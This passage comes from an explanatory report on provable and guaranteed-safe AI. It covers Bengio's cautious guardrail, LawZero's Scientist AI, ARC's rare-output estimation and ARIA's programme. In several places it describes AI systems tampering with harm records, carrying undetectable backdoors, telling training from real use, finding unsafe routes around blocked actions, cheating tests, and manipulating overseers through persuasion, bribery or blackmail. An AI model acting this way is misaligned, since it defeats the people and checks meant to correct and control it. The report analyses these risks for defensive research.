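for every action at every time. The observations don't have to be independent of one another, which is important because an AI system's actions affect what it observes later.

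In the proof, the evidence seldom counts heavily against the true theory, because that theory produced it. The chance that the theory's weight ever falls below *δw* is at most *δ*. While the weight stays above that level, it is also above *α*, which is enough to keep the theory on the plausible list because the combined weight of all theories can't exceed 1. The highest probability of harm given by any theory on the list is then at least as high as the true probability.

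### Three theories about a power line

Suppose the AI system that runs the town's battery proposes letting the line carry 105 MW for an hour, which is 5 MW above its safe limit. Nobody can prove what the line will do, but engineers have three theories about its condition. They also have records of five earlier hours at 105 MW, all without a failure.

| Theory | Chance of failure per hour | Prior weight | Chance of five hours without failure | New weight |
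|---|---|---|---|---|
| The line is sound | 1% | 60% | 95.1% | 76.0% |
| The line is worn | 10% | 30% | 59.0% | 23.6% |
| The line is cracked | 50% | 10% | 3.1% | 0.4% |

With the new weights, the three failure rates average 3.3%. A guardrail that used this average would allow the plan if the limit were 5%.

The engineers want the cautious estimate to hold with 90% probability, whichever theory is true. The smallest prior weight is 10%, so *α* must be below 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01. With *α* at 0.009, the guardrail keeps the first two theories and drops the cracked-line theory. The cautious estimate is 10%, so the guardrail rejects the plan. If the engineers wanted 99% confidence, *α* would have to be below 0.001. The guardrail would then keep the cracked-line theory, and the cautious estimate would be 50%.

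More evidence makes the guardrail less cautious. At 90% confidence, it drops the worn line from its list after 43 hours without a failure, and its estimate falls to 1%. But collecting that evidence by overloading the line would mean taking the risk that the guardrail should prevent.

The bound also requires the true theory to be one of the three. Suppose a neighbouring town has started drawing electricity through the line, which makes the real chance of failure 80%. The cautious estimate would still be 10%, and nothing in the calculation would reveal the mistake. Considering more theories makes such an omission less likely, but it also leaves less prior weight for each. *α* then has to be smaller, and the guardrail has to account for more far-fetched dangers.

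### The exploding slot machine

Bengio and colleagues tested the guardrail in a simulated gambling game. In each round, an agent chose one of ten options, whose payoffs depended on ten features. The agent didn't know which features paid, so there were 2¹⁰ = 1,024 theories to consider. A payoff above a certain level caused an explosion that ended the game, so the most profitable options were also the most dangerous.

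With *α* close to 0, the guardrail rejected almost every option, which prevented most explosions but also lost most of the reward. With *α* close to 1, it rejected few options and the machine often exploded. At values in between, it did roughly as well as a guardrail that used the weighted average. All 1,024 theories started with equal weight, so a 95% guarantee would have required *α* to be below about 0.00005, which is well within the range where the guardrail allows very little.

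Even a guardrail that used the true theory often failed when it allowed actions with up to a 10% chance of causing an explosion. A game lasted up to 25 rounds, and a 10% risk in each of 25 rounds gives a 93% chance of at least one explosion. The limit on the risk of each action therefore has to be much lower than the total risk people would accept.

Measuring harm creates another problem. One theory might predict when harm occurs, and another when somebody records it. As long as the records are accurate, the evidence can't distinguish the two theories. An AI system that tampers with the records could then cause harm that the second theory doesn't count. The cautious rule keeps both theories under consideration, so if the theory of actual harm predicts that tampering causes harm, the guardrail can reject the first attempt to tamper.

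Nobody can list every serious theory of the world and calculate its weight exactly. Bengio and colleagues suggest training neural networks to approximate the weights and to search for cautious theories. They leave open how to correct for the networks' errors and how to stop an agent from learning to exploit those errors.

### Scientist AI

Bengio's larger plan for producing such estimates is Scientist AI, a system proposed in 2025 that would explain and predict the world without pursuing goals. Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *The Scientist AI*, describe agency as a combination of intelligence, goals and the means to act. They want to increase the first while limiting the other two. Bengio founded LawZero, a nonprofit in Montreal, in June 2025 to build the system, with $40 million from philanthropists, according to Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?*

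Its central part, the Predictor, takes a statement and returns the probability that it is true. Before training, another program separates facts from claims. A verified temperature measurement enters the data as a fact, while a newspaper's forecast enters only as a record that the newspaper made it. The Predictor then has to estimate how likely the forecast is to be true, instead of learning to imitate the newspaper's writing.

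Training must also never reward the Predictor for the effects of its answers, a requirement that LawZero calls consequence invariance. LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI* gives the example of a footballer who predicts that Brazil will lose and then makes the prediction come true by playing badly. The Predictor may forecast the effects of its own answers, but its training uses only a fixed set of past data, so training cannot reward it for changing the world to fit a forecast.

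A guardrail uses the Predictor to decide which answers to release. In LawZero's example, a user asks whether a procedure would produce at least five grams of a deadly toxin. The Predictor puts the chance at 55%. It also estimates a 30% chance that releasing this figure would lead to serious harm, so the system withholds the answer. The guardrail compares the risk of answering with the risk of not answering, so dangers that exist either way don't count against an answer.

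The Predictor's probabilities should also be consistent with one another. If asked directly about the power line, it should give a 3.3% chance of failure, the same figure it would get by averaging over the three theories. *Latent Coherence* (2026) describes a test of this consistency for leading language models. It cites earlier evidence that language models break even simpler rules, such as the rule that the probabilities of a statement being true and being false must add up to 100%.

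### A bound on dangerous predictors

In July 2026, LawZero published a formal argument that training is unlikely to produce a Predictor with hidden goals. Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, call a Predictor dangerous if using it behind the guardrail would raise the risk of a specified harm by more than an accepted amount. They prove that

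probability that training produces a dangerous Predictor ≤ *C* × *R*

The definition of *R* groups Predictors by their score on the training objective. *R* is the largest share of dangerous Predictors in any group before training starts. *C* is the largest factor by which training can multiply that share within a group. If *R* were one in a billion and *C* were 1,000, the probability would be at most one in a million.

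The argument that *R* is tiny depends on how many mistakes a serious harm would require. Suppose the guardrail monitors a mental-health chatbot. To harm 100 users gradually, a dangerous Predictor might have to misjudge 100 messages to each of them, always in the harmful direction. If 1% of Predictors made any given mistake, and the mistakes were independent, the share making all 10,000 would be 0.01¹⁰⁰⁰⁰, or 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰.

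This is the same kind of calculation as the one about ten independent layers, with the same weakness. One false belief about how vulnerable people react could cause all 10,000 mistakes. If 1% of Predictors held that belief, *R* would be at least 1%. Bengio and colleagues say their figure is only illustrative and that the theorem does not assume independence. They acknowledge that dangerous Predictors could be much more common if the training objective barely penalises the relevant mistakes.

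The proof takes only a few lines once *C* and *R* are defined, and the bound depends almost entirely on their values, which nobody can calculate directly. Researchers could train many Predictors and look for dangerous ones. This might show that *R* is large, but finding none would not prove that *R* is small.

Even a perfect, honest Predictor could miss a hazard that its data don't reveal. The theorem also doesn't cover deliberate misuse or AI agents that other developers build on top of the Predictor. LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) therefore describes the result as a formal case that rests on assumptions, "not an absolute guarantee".

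LawZero's evidence so far is mostly theoretical. An experiment on its research page tested existing language models with 8 to 32 billion weights, not Scientist AI. Researchers disturbed each model's internal activity while it processed one sentence, then asked it which sentence was affected. The models could easily tell, often with perfect accuracy. Some training methods cause similar disturbances, so a model might be able to tell training from real use, which is a reason to worry about training in general.

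LawZero (2026) announced in September that Canada and Germany would provide up to 300 million Canadian dollars. LawZero plans to demonstrate its first working products in 2027, starting with a guardrail for other companies' models. The guardrail may partly avoid the cost problem Dung and Mai identified, because companies could add it without replacing their own systems.

### Heuristic arguments

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit research group, studies the inside of networks instead of theories about the world. Compact proofs like those of Gross and colleagues have to allow for the worst combination of a network's irregularities. Suppose 10,000 small irregularities can each push an output up or down by 0.01. Without more information about them, a proof has to allow for a total change of 100. If the irregularities' effects are independent and equally likely to go either way,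 the total is typically only about 1.

A heuristic argument treats quantities as independent unless there is evidence of a connection. Paul Christiano and colleagues studied this rule in 2022 as the "presumption of independence". Such an argument gives a best estimate, which can rise or fall as people learn more. A proved bound remains true as long as its premises hold, but it may be too loose to be useful.

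The two-unit network from the discussion of robustness proofs shows the difference. It adds the outputs of two units, one active for positive inputs and the other for negative inputs. Suppose the input is equally likely to be anywhere between −1 and 1, and we want the probability that the output exceeds 1.5. Each unit is active half the time. If they were independent, both would be active a quarter of the time, and their sum would exceed 1.5 in an eighth of those cases, so our first estimate is 1/32, or about 3%. If we then notice that the units are never active together, we can revise the estimate to zero, which is correct.

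This example needs only one revision, but a large network may contain billions of connections that affect the answer. Nobody yet has a general method for finding the ones that matter.

### Estimating outputs too rare to see

Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, tested related ideas at ARC. They used three small transformers, with one, two and four layers, and eight ways of generating random text. They tried to estimate how often a model would choose a particular next token, for tokens with true probabilities between one in 100,000 and one in a billion.

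Each method could run the model 65,536 times, too few to expect any of these tokens to appear even once. Wu and Hilton obtained the true values separately from about 4.3 billion runs, which is only just enough for the rarest tokens, since they would appear about four times.

Two of their methods use importance sampling, which makes the rare output more common and then corrects for the change. Suppose the output appears only when the input contains a word that occurs in one input in a million. A researcher could generate inputs in which the word occurs one time in ten, then count each appearance of the output as 1/100,000 of an appearance. This works well if the method finds inputs that produce the output, but if it finds none, the estimate is zero.

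The other approach doesn't need an example of the output. Quadratic Logit Decomposition (QLD) records the model's internal state on each run and splits it into two parts. It then combines every first part with every second part, as if they were independent, which turns 65,536 real states into about 4.3 billion artificial ones. Suppose the output requires an unusual value in both parts, and each value occurs once in 10,000 runs. The real runs would contain each value about six or seven times, but almost certainly never both together. Recombining the parts gives an estimate of about one in 100 million.

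Both approaches beat ordinary sampling, and importance sampling was generally the better of the two. Wu and Hilton are still interested in methods like QLD because training a model to lower the estimate these methods produce might remove a dangerous behaviour before anyone has found an input that triggers it. Training against examples found by importance sampling, by contrast, is much like the adversarial training that developers already do.

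*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) looks more closely at where these methods go wrong. QLD ensures that the two parts are uncorrelated, but uncorrelated quantities can still depend on each other. Wind and rain, for example, might show no overall correlation but still reach their extremes together in a storm. In the paper's tests, this dependence mostly made QLD overestimate the probability of rare outputs. Importance sampling often gave an estimate of zero for the rarest ones. Wu and Hilton had adjusted such estimates using the known true probabilities, which nobody would have for a real catastrophe.

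Parulekar and Liu's alternative method estimates the probability of a rare event in stages. It keeps the internal states that come closest to producing the output, generates similar states from them, and repeats. If a tenth of the states pass each stage, nine stages correspond to a probability of one in a billion. The method avoids treating the two parts as independent, but it still relies on a fitted description of which internal states are normal.

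Which method is better depends on the cost of mistakes. Wu and Hilton scored an estimate *q* of a true probability *p* by

loss = *p*/*q* − ln(*p*/*q*) − 1

An estimate ten times too low has a loss of 6.7, while one ten times too high has a loss of 1.4. When underestimates were penalized this heavily, QLD could score better because it tended to overestimate. When both kinds of error were penalized about equally, the new method beat QLD on the one-layer and four-layer models and nearly tied with it on the two-layer model. For catastrophic risks, overestimating is usually the safer mistake, though an estimate that is always high would stop people from using the system.

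### Whether "guarantee" is the right word

Bengio's 2024 result is a mathematical guarantee, because the bound holds with a stated probability if the true theory is on the list and the weights are exact. Once a neural network approximates the weights, the proof no longer applies to the number that the guardrail uses. Engineers can add a margin. If the network's estimate may be two percentage points too low, a guardrail with a 5% limit should reject any action with an estimate above 3%. But they would have to measure that error by testing, and an agent that searches for actions the network misjudges will find larger errors than random tests do.

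The claims about Scientist AI's accuracy assume enough data and computation but do not specify how much is enough. Dalrymple and colleagues do not consider an estimate a strong guarantee if it is right only after unlimited computation.

ARC's methods produce estimates, and an estimate can be too low even when every step of the reasoning is valid. Each estimate also applies only to inputs drawn at random from a particular distribution. Even if the estimated probability of failure is low and accurate, an attacker who finds the right input can make the model fail every time.

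Unlike testing, these methods can still raise an alarm about a failure that has never happened. A high estimate is useful even if it is unreliable, because people can investigate or choose a safer action. Approving a dangerous action because the estimate is low requires much stronger evidence that the method leaves nothing important out. The evidence so far comes from a simulated gambling game and transformers with at most four layers.

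## Whether guarantees are necessary and can arrive in time

Some supporters of mathematical guarantees think nothing weaker can protect people from an AI system more capable than they are. Critics answer that a guarantee is of little use if it comes after the danger. Both could be right, in which case the world would lack an adequate safeguard when it needs one.

### The argument that only proof will do

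Tegmark and Omohundro call provable safety the only path to controllable artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can match people at most intellectual work. Their argument, combined with a similar one by Dalrymple and colleagues, has four premises:

1. If no proof exists that a computer system is safe, there must be some way to make it behave unsafely.
2. A sufficiently capable adversary will find that way.
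3. Testing cannot show that there is nothing to find.
4. If a proof does exist, there is nothing to find.

A system could be safe even if nobody had proved it safe. But its owners would then have to rely on evidence, and Tegmark and Omohundro point out that a clever adversary can fake evidence. They say that anyone who prefers another method should explain in detail how it guarantees success.

Dalrymple and colleagues claim a little less. They expect strong guarantees to require a mathematical model of the world once AI systems substantially increase the risk of catastrophic misuse. However, they allow that researchers could instead extract an understandable set of rules from a neural network and prove things about those rules directly. They suspect this would often be harder. For example, it may be easier to model the game of chess than a strong player, whose know-how, unlike the rules,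 does not fit on a page.

### Systems that are safe without a usable proof

Tegmark and Omohundro base their first premise on Kurt Gödel's completeness theorem, which is different from the incompleteness theorem behind Vassilev's argument about guardrails. By the completeness theorem, if a statement is true in every situation that fits a set of axioms, it has a proof from those axioms.

A computer has a finite number of possible states, so in principle someone could start from every permitted state, follow every possible input, and check whether the computer ever reaches a forbidden state. If it never does, the record of the search is a proof of safety. Otherwise, the record shows how to break the system.

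This is correct, but the proof may be far too long to use. A device with one kilobyte of memory has 2⁸¹⁹² possible states, or about 10²⁴⁶⁶. When engineers fail to find a proof, the system may have a flaw, or it may be safe for reasons that nobody can express briefly, as could be the case for a large language model. The premise also covers only what happens inside the computer. Harm to people depends on the world outside, so a proof about harm also needs a world model.

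### Holes that nobody can find

A system can have a hole that nobody is able to find. Suppose a lock opens only with a 256-bit key. A thief who guesses the key can open it, so the claim that only people given the key can open the lock is false. But there are about 10⁷⁷ possible keys, and a machine that had tried a billion billion of them every second since the Big Bang would have tried less than one in 10⁴¹. Tegmark and Omohundro rely on cryptographic keys throughout their design, so they already accept some holes as harmless.

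Their second premise is more plausible if it covers only holes that a feasible search could find. That still includes many holes, because a capable AI system doesn't guess at random. Claude found hundreds of bugs that years of automated testing had missed, and the UK's AI Security Institute has found a way around the safeguards of every system it has tested.

Blocking an AI agent's dangerous actions can also lead it to look for others. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026), a review of 38 studies, describes an experiment with agents that carry out transactions. The safeguard blocked 94% of unsafe actions, but in most settings the agents completed fewer than 5% of tasks both safely and correctly, because they found other unsafe routes. An agent can do this without malice, since the blocked action may just have been the most obvious way to finish the job.

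The premise is therefore probably true of most filters and ordinary software, and false of well-made cryptography. Gödel's theorem can't settle where other safeguards fall between those two, because that is an empirical question.

### Testing and the history of bridges

The premise about testing is the strongest of the four. Dalrymple and colleagues add an extreme case to the problems described earlier. Someone can give a model a backdoor that is as hard to detect as a cryptographic key is to guess. Testers who don't know the trigger could run the model for years without seeing anything wrong.

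They also compare AI with bridges. About a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within a decade. Once engineers had a deeper theory of structures, the failure rate fell below 0.4% per decade.

The comparison with bridges supports using theory, but it doesn't show that proofs are necessary. Bridge engineers calculate loads, add generous margins, inspect the structure and accept that a few bridges will fail. Dalrymple and colleagues themselves say that the case for a system's safety can draw on evidence, theory or both. But a failure rate of 0.4% per decade would be alarming for a system that could kill millions of people, and AI safeguards, unlike bridges, may have to withstand an opponent that studies their design.

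### Attacks on the assumptions

A proof rules out vulnerabilities only if its assumptions are true. An adversary that can't break the proven system can look for a mistake in the world model, the specification, the hardware or the proof checker, or it can try to manipulate people. Tegmark and Omohundro expect AGI systems to be able to do this through persuasion, bribery or blackmail, so they want to take dangerous decisions away from small groups. But in their design, people may still vote on the rules that control the machines.

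This creates a dilemma for the argument that guarantees are necessary. If a capable adversary finds every hole, a proof is not enough either, because nobody can prove that its assumptions leave nothing out. If some holes are too hard to find, good enough layers of safeguards might also be safe, so proof is not strictly necessary.

The argument survives only as a comparison between checking assumptions and checking code. Ammann writes in the 2026 version of *Safeguarded AI* that trust concentrates in the specifications and assumptions as verification grows. People therefore know what to audit. Suppose reviewers can check either 100 pages of assumptions or 100,000 pages of code, and one page in 1,000 contains a serious flaw. The assumptions have about a 90% chance of being free of flaws, while the code almost certainly contains some. But a page about human biology is much harder to get right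 than a page of code. If one in 20 pages of assumptions were flawed, the chance that all 100 were sound would fall below 1%.

### A guarantee that arrives late

Even a perfect guarantee reduces risk only if it is ready in time, covers the danger and gets used. A rough way to compare safety methods is to multiply four numbers:

share of risk removed = chance of being ready × share of the danger covered × share of developers who adopt it × effectiveness where used

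The figures below are invented to show how the calculation works.

| Method | Ready in time | Danger covered | Adopted | Effectiveness | Risk removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guarantees | 30% | 20% | 30% | 99% | 1.8% |
| Layers | 100% | 80% | 80% | 50% | 32% |

Raising the effectiveness of guarantees from 99% to 100% would barely change how much risk they remove, whereas having them ready sooner could more than triple it, which is the critics' main point. A defender of guarantees can reply that the 50% figure for layers applies to today's systems. Against an AI system far more capable than its overseers, layers might be only 1% effective and remove 0.6% of the risk, less than guarantees would. So the two sides disagree partly about which systems they are preparing for.

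The multiplication also overstates how well any method of containing AI would work. If nine of ten developers contain their most dangerous systems, a criminal can still use the tenth developer's. Protecting possible targets doesn't have this problem, because a water company that installs verified software makes its own pumps harder to attack, whatever other companies do.

Because nobody knows when dangerous capabilities will appear, Dalrymple and colleagues recommend funding both cheap methods with weaker assurance and expensive ones with stronger assurance, and using the best available at each stage. This is sensible advice for a research budget, but it means relying on something weaker than a guarantee until the stronger methods are ready.

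### A tool in a loop

Developers could use AI as a tool for writing verified software instead of building a powerful AI agent and having to prove things about it. Hatfield-Dodds thinks this can't replace work on AI safety, partly because people would keep using neural networks wherever they outperform explicit software.

He also argues that a tool doesn't stay a tool. Suppose a company releases a system that only answers questions. Anyone who can use it could write this:

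```
while True:
    action = tool("What should the robot do next?")
    robot.carry_out(action)
```

The system still does nothing except answer questions, but the program as a whole is an agent that acts in the world.

A supporter of GS AI could put a proof checker between the second line and the third. This works if the person who writes the loop wants the checker. Tegmark and Omohundro would make the robot's hardware reject unproved commands, which again requires worldwide hardware standards. The loop is therefore a problem of adoption that better proofs wouldn't solve.

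Dalrymple's approach partly addresses the performance problem because it doesn't need ordinary code to perform as well as neural networks. In the interview with The Cognitive Revolution, he describes putting a large, unsafe AI system in a secure container, where it produces software and small neural networks that each do one job. Only products with a proof leave the container. This keeps some of the benefits of machine learning, but it doesn't help with tasks that need the large network itself, such as open-ended conversation.

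### Who pays the safety tax

Dalrymple and colleagues argue that guarantees could eventually take little work per system, because the same specification and verification method can serve many systems. Developers have to repeat thorough tests for every new AI system, which tempts them to cut corners.

Suppose testing costs $6 million per system, while verification costs $100 million once for a world model, a specification and tools, plus $1 million per system. Verification is then cheaper overall if there are more than 20 systems. But if engineers had to spend $10 million updating the world model for each new system, verification would always cost more. A world model can also be reused only within its field. A model of a power grid helps to verify the next grid controller, but not a system that plans drug trials.

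The calculation leaves out lost capability, which may be the larger cost. Dalrymple estimates that tasks for which people could write a specification with a single correct answer generate 5–12% of GDP. Tegmark and Omohundro put the world economy at $105 trillion in 2023, so those tasks would be worth about $5 trillion to $13 trillion a year. A company that limited itself to them would leave about nine tenths of the economy to its competitors.

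Tegmark and Omohundro ask whether human survival is worth $1 trillion or $50 trillion. Either price would be reasonable for humanity as a whole, but a single company would bear all the costs of its restraint and receive a tiny share of the benefit. Tegmark and Omohundro therefore want governments to require proofs of safety, much as the US Food and Drug Administration requires evidence about new drugs. A national rule would stop domestic competitors from undercutting one another, but it wouldn't bind companies in other countries.

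In some fields the safety tax could be negative, because a guarantee would let operators who don't trust AI at all start using it. Ammann estimates the benefits of applications such as grid balancing and clinical trial design at hundreds of millions of pounds a year.

Evidence about how much safeguards hinder AI agents is still limited. Dantas and colleagues call the drop in completed tasks in the transaction experiment the "verifier tax", but the finding comes from one study. They also give seven of their nine main conclusions the lowest rating for certainty.

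### When AI began to help

Tegmark and Omohundro wrote in 2023 that automated theorem proving was about to change as suddenly as other parts of AI had changed around 2014. The best system they cited had proved 82.6% of a collection of theorems that people had already proved.

Dickson's fourth challenge in *Limitations on formal verification for AI safety* was that AI would not transform the whole process of verification until it was too late. He accepted that AI would help to find proofs, but saw little sign that it would help with modelling the world and writing specifications. He reasoned that an AGI would be roughly as able as a human expert, and experts had already spent millions of hours on the underlying science, so he expected major help to come only from superintelligence, if at all. Omohundro replied in a comment that both the need for verification and the technology might soon change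 quickly, and agreed that the transition could involve "great hardship and loss of life".

Proof-finding has since improved greatly. OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* (2026), published in August, presented new results on ten long-standing problems. Aaronson's *The Mathocalypse* (2026) reports that OpenAI released 372 more results on 6 October, including a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture. According to Quanta Magazine's *As AI Closed In on ‘Unique Games’ Proof* (2026), three computer scientists who had heard rumours of the proof rushed to publish their own milestone result before it appeared.

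The conjecture, by Subhash Khot, concerns problems that are hard to solve even approximately. One such problem is to divide the points of a network into two groups so that as many links as possible run between the groups. A known method always achieves at least 87.8% of the maximum number of such links. The conjecture implies that no efficient method can guarantee more, unless every problem whose solutions are quick to check is also quick to solve.

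For GS AI, how people came to trust the proof matters more than its subject. The proof assistant Lean has checked a version of it. According to Aaronson, apparently no human had yet understood the proof when OpenAI released it, and Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked towards a proof for years, found much of the text unclear. The Lean check meant people could still rely on the result, just as GS AI would have them rely on a proof from an AI system they neither understand nor trust. Not all of OpenAI's results have such a check, and the *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026), a catalogue of the results in computer science and related fields, repeats OpenAI's warning that some of those without one "could have issues".

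### The slower work of modelling

An AI system that has to keep a city's water safe starts without an exact statement of what to prove, whereas mathematicians had agreed on the exact statement of the Unique Games Conjecture more than 20 years before anyone proved it.

Dantas and colleagues identify specification as the bottleneck in making AI agents safe. On one test, language models translated plain-English descriptions into a formal planning language, and only 24.8% to 34.2% of the translations had the right meaning. If a plan depended on five such translations, each with an independent 34% chance of being right, all five would be right about 0.5% of the time. The review covers studies found by May 2026, so the best current models may do better, but it describes no advance comparable to the one in theorem proving.

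Slow modelling limits the benefit of fast proofs. Suppose proofs took 70% of the work on a verified system, and modelling and specification took the other 30%. If AI made the proofs 350 times faster, the speed-up that Theorem estimated for its textbook project, the whole job would still take 30.2% as long as before, making it only 3.3 times faster. Even instant proofs would barely increase that.

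ARIA's Safeguarded AI programme gives some idea of how much human work modelling involves. One team is building mathematical models of the medicine supply chain and interviewed more than 80 people who work in it, according to ARIA. For a model that covers much of science, Dalrymple imagines thousands or even hundreds of thousands of scientists auditing specifications with help from AI. A team of 100,000 working for one year would put in 5,000 times the effort that went into the proof of the seL4 kernel.

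Modelling has become faster where a precise description already exists, as with the fuzz tests for the 123 libraries. Ammann cites another example, in which Claude Opus 4.6 rebuilt a 16,000-line bioinformatics toolkit on its own. The job would have taken an engineer 2 to 17 weeks. The existing toolkit showed what the new one had to do.

Dickson was too pessimistic about software, where faster proofs have already made verification practical on a much larger scale, but his challenge still applies to people, diseases and economies.

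### ARIA's £59 million programme

ARIA, the British agency that funds Safeguarded AI, has had to deal with the timing problem in practice. Dalrymple's original plan for the programme, published in early 2024, was to show that AI could do valuable work in safety-critical fields under mathematical guarantees. That success would then help persuade governments and companies to let powerful AI act only through a verified "gatekeeper".

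The programme began in mid-2024 with three parts: modelling and proof tools, machine learning, and applications. According to ARIA, £18 million, almost a third of the budget, would have gone to a non-profit organisation to develop the machine learning. Up to five teams received funding for three and a half months to write full proposals.

ARIA cancelled the competition shortly before applications closed. In ARIA's account from November 2025, Dalrymple says every leading model of the previous 12 months had been more capable than he expected. He thought general models would soon be able to do most of what the specialised system was for, and that he would probably choose none of the applicants. He mentioned this to ARIA's chief technology officer, who replied, "What if we just stop it right now?" The chief executive agreed.

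AI had begun to help sooner than the programme assumed, the opposite of what Dickson feared. But the same progress undermined the plan for a gatekeeper. ARIA says this progress falsified the hypothesis that developers might not make high-risk AI openly available, and a gatekeeper offers little protection if people can get similar help from a system without one. ARIA therefore also dropped a planned second round of projects on physical systems such as energy networks, although the first-round projects could finish.

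The money for machine learning went to the tools instead, and the applications now begin with cybersecurity. Dalrymple's leading idea in late 2025 was a formally verified firewall for power grids, water systems and air traffic control. Many of these systems now use the internet to send signals that once travelled along dedicated wires. He explained the new direction by saying that software projects produce results faster and that people will need ways to oversee long research projects carried out by AI. The new plan also depends less on international agreement, since a firewall protects a power station even if nobody else installs one.

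The tools might also improve AI systems. Dalrymple hopes that AI companies will use them in training, where a proof checker would reward a model only if its code worked in every case. A model can cheat on ordinary tests by handling only the cases they include. A proof checker would be much harder to cheat, as long as the model couldn't change the specification.

Dalrymple announced in April 2026 that he was stepping down as programme director. He became a technical adviser, and Ammann took over. Ammann's new plan, published in May, lists as an open question whether leading AI models will remain reasonably steerable through 2030. AI agents will do much of the work of writing models and proofs, so the programme depends partly on how well other researchers align AI, even though it was designed to avoid trusting AI.

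ARIA invited bids until 1 July for cybersecurity projects in which some teams would build verified components and another would attack them. It has since opened a rolling call for more builders, who will work in eight-week sprints, but has not yet announced the winners of the first call. ARIA's *Funded projects* lists some theory projects as closed and others as active, including one at Oxford on certifying AI agents.

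Most of the programme's results so far are theoretical. In the interview with The Cognitive Revolution, Dalrymple said that a document of several hundred pages, due in September, would set out the theory of large-scale world models. Programmers had begun work on Kolm, a database that checks proofs while many AI agents build them together. He expected useful tools for modelling the world at the end of 2027, when the programme ends.

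### What Dalrymple thinks now

In 2022, Dalrymple predicted that his approach would take five to ten years. Connor Leahy, who also works on AI safety, thought it would take 30 to 60. Dalrymple now considers even his own schedule too slow. He told The Cognitive Revolution that the method "would need to have been ready now" to prevent anyone from deploying a dangerous superintelligence.

Dalrymple still believes the engineering is possible. For tasks where people can reliably audit the specification, he thinks a container could hold a superintelligence for at least 20 or 30 years, until new physics became a concern. But he has given up on an agreement to slow down. At the end of 2025, Reuters reported on a Chinese effort to build the advanced chip-making machines that only the Dutch company ASML supplies. Whether or not the effort succeeds, Dalrymple argues, China now has reason to think it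 can catch up, so neither China nor the United States will wait. He thinks the two countries could still agree to keep the most capable models away from the public.

He now expects rogue AI systems to exist alongside a larger number of well-behaved ones. Formal tools would help the well-behaved systems prove things to one another and cooperate on defence. The same tools could also verify physical defences with a narrow purpose. For example, proving that an automated factory can make only protective masks is much easier than proving that a genetic sequence is harmless.

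This plan depends on most powerful AI systems being well aligned, and Dalrymple has become much more confident that they will be. In January 2026 he lowered his estimate of the chance that AI causes human extinction, even if alignment research made no further progress, from 40–50% to 5–8%, according to Transformer's *No, alignment isn’t solved*. He has since put the chance of doom below 5%. He has partly returned to an old opinion. In *LLM Alignment, ethical and mathematical realism*, a published dialogue, he recalls writing 14 years earlier that he wasn't worried about AI, because minds would naturally be drawn towards valuing something like sophistication.

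His main evidence is that recent models have given wise answers in his long conversations with them. He admits that he can't pass this evidence on, so other people have little reason to adopt his estimate. Jan Leike, who leads a team on alignment at Anthropic, told Transformer that researchers are still working "on easy mode" because today's models aren't really superhuman. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research expects many current methods to break down once models are far beyond human ability. Dalrymple and his co-authors argued in 2024 that guarantees were necessary for such systems, but he no longer expects the guarantees to be ready before the systems are.

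## Proof as one layer among several

Developers can reduce risk by formally verifying some layers of protection, even before anyone can guarantee that a whole AI system is safe. Quinn Dougherty supports this use of proof, though he doubts that anyone will verify large neural networks in time. He calls formal verification a source of Swiss cheese, because a proof can make one module solid while the system around it still has holes. Dougherty has renamed his newsletter, which was about GS AI, to reflect this view.

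Some people who otherwise disagree about guarantees share much of this position. Dalrymple and colleagues recommended several layers of protection alongside their guarantees. Hatfield-Dodds, one of their critics, considers verification important as one approach among several and objects mainly to exaggerated claims about it. Anthropic, which uses layered safeguards to protect its own models, argues that the standard defences against cyberattacks are no longer enough and that people need ways to prove that code has no bugs. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) places verification beside risk assessment, specification and design.

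Steve Omohundro is less satisfied with layered safeguards because he regards every unproven aspect of a system as a potential vulnerability. He accepts, however, that engineers will combine proven components in unproven ways for some time. According to Dougherty, Omohundro would rather close the world-specification gap than fully embrace defence in depth.

If a component is too unpredictable to verify, Omohundro would design the system so that its safety doesn't depend on that component. For example, nobody can predict how long a program will take to solve certain hard puzzles. But engineers can design the system to stop the program after ten seconds and switch to a safe fallback, then prove that the system always responds in time. It is harder to imagine an equivalent safeguard for an AI system's advice, because a fallback can take over only if something detects that the advice is bad.

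### What a verified layer adds

The three layers in the earlier example each fail 10% of the time, with a 0.5% chance of a common cause that disables them all. Together they fail about 0.59% of the time. Suppose we add a verified layer that stops every attack as long as the premises of its proof are true, and that those premises are false 2% of the time.

If the premises fail independently of the other layers, the probability that everything fails is 0.0059 × 0.02, or about 0.00012 (roughly one in 8,500). But if the premises fail whenever the common cause occurs, the probability stays near 0.005, or one in 200. In that case, an ordinary fourth layer that failed 10% of the time would do almost as well.

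| Chance that the common cause also breaks the proof's premises | Probability that all four layers fail |
|---|---|
| 2% (no connection) | 0.012% |
| 10% | 0.052% |
| 50% | 0.25% |
| 100% | 0.50% |

In the last row, a stronger proof would barely help, because the common cause accounts for nearly all the remaining risk. Suppose that cause is theft of the model's weights, which makes a verified filter as useless as an ordinary one. If the developer instead used verification to prevent 90% of thefts, the original three layers would fail together only about 0.14% of the time, even without a fourth.

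Pairing a verified layer with an ordinary one also has an advantage over pairing two ordinary layers. In 2012, John Rushby, a computer scientist at SRI International, and the reliability theorist Bev Littlewood worked out the mathematics for an ordinary component paired with one that is "possibly perfect", meaning that it either never fails or has a flaw that nobody has found.

Suppose an ordinary layer misses 10% of attacks, and there is a 10% chance that a premise behind the verified layer is false. If the premise is false, the verified layer may stop none of the attacks that the ordinary layer misses, so the probability that both miss an attack is at most 0.1 × 0.1 = 1%. In the earlier example, two ordinary layers that each missed 10% let through 3.25% because they tended to miss the same hard cases. The verified layer avoids this problem because its premises are true or false regardless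 of which attack arrives.

Multiplying the two safeguards' failure probabilities is invalid if a single mistake can affect both. For example, engineers who misunderstand how attackers reach a system might train a poor filter and also base the proof on a false premise.

A verified layer helps most against an attacker who keeps trying. For example, a system might have three independent layers that each miss 10% of attempts. A fourth could be either an ordinary layer that independently misses 2% of attempts or a verified layer with a 2% chance of resting on a false premise, in which case it stops nothing.

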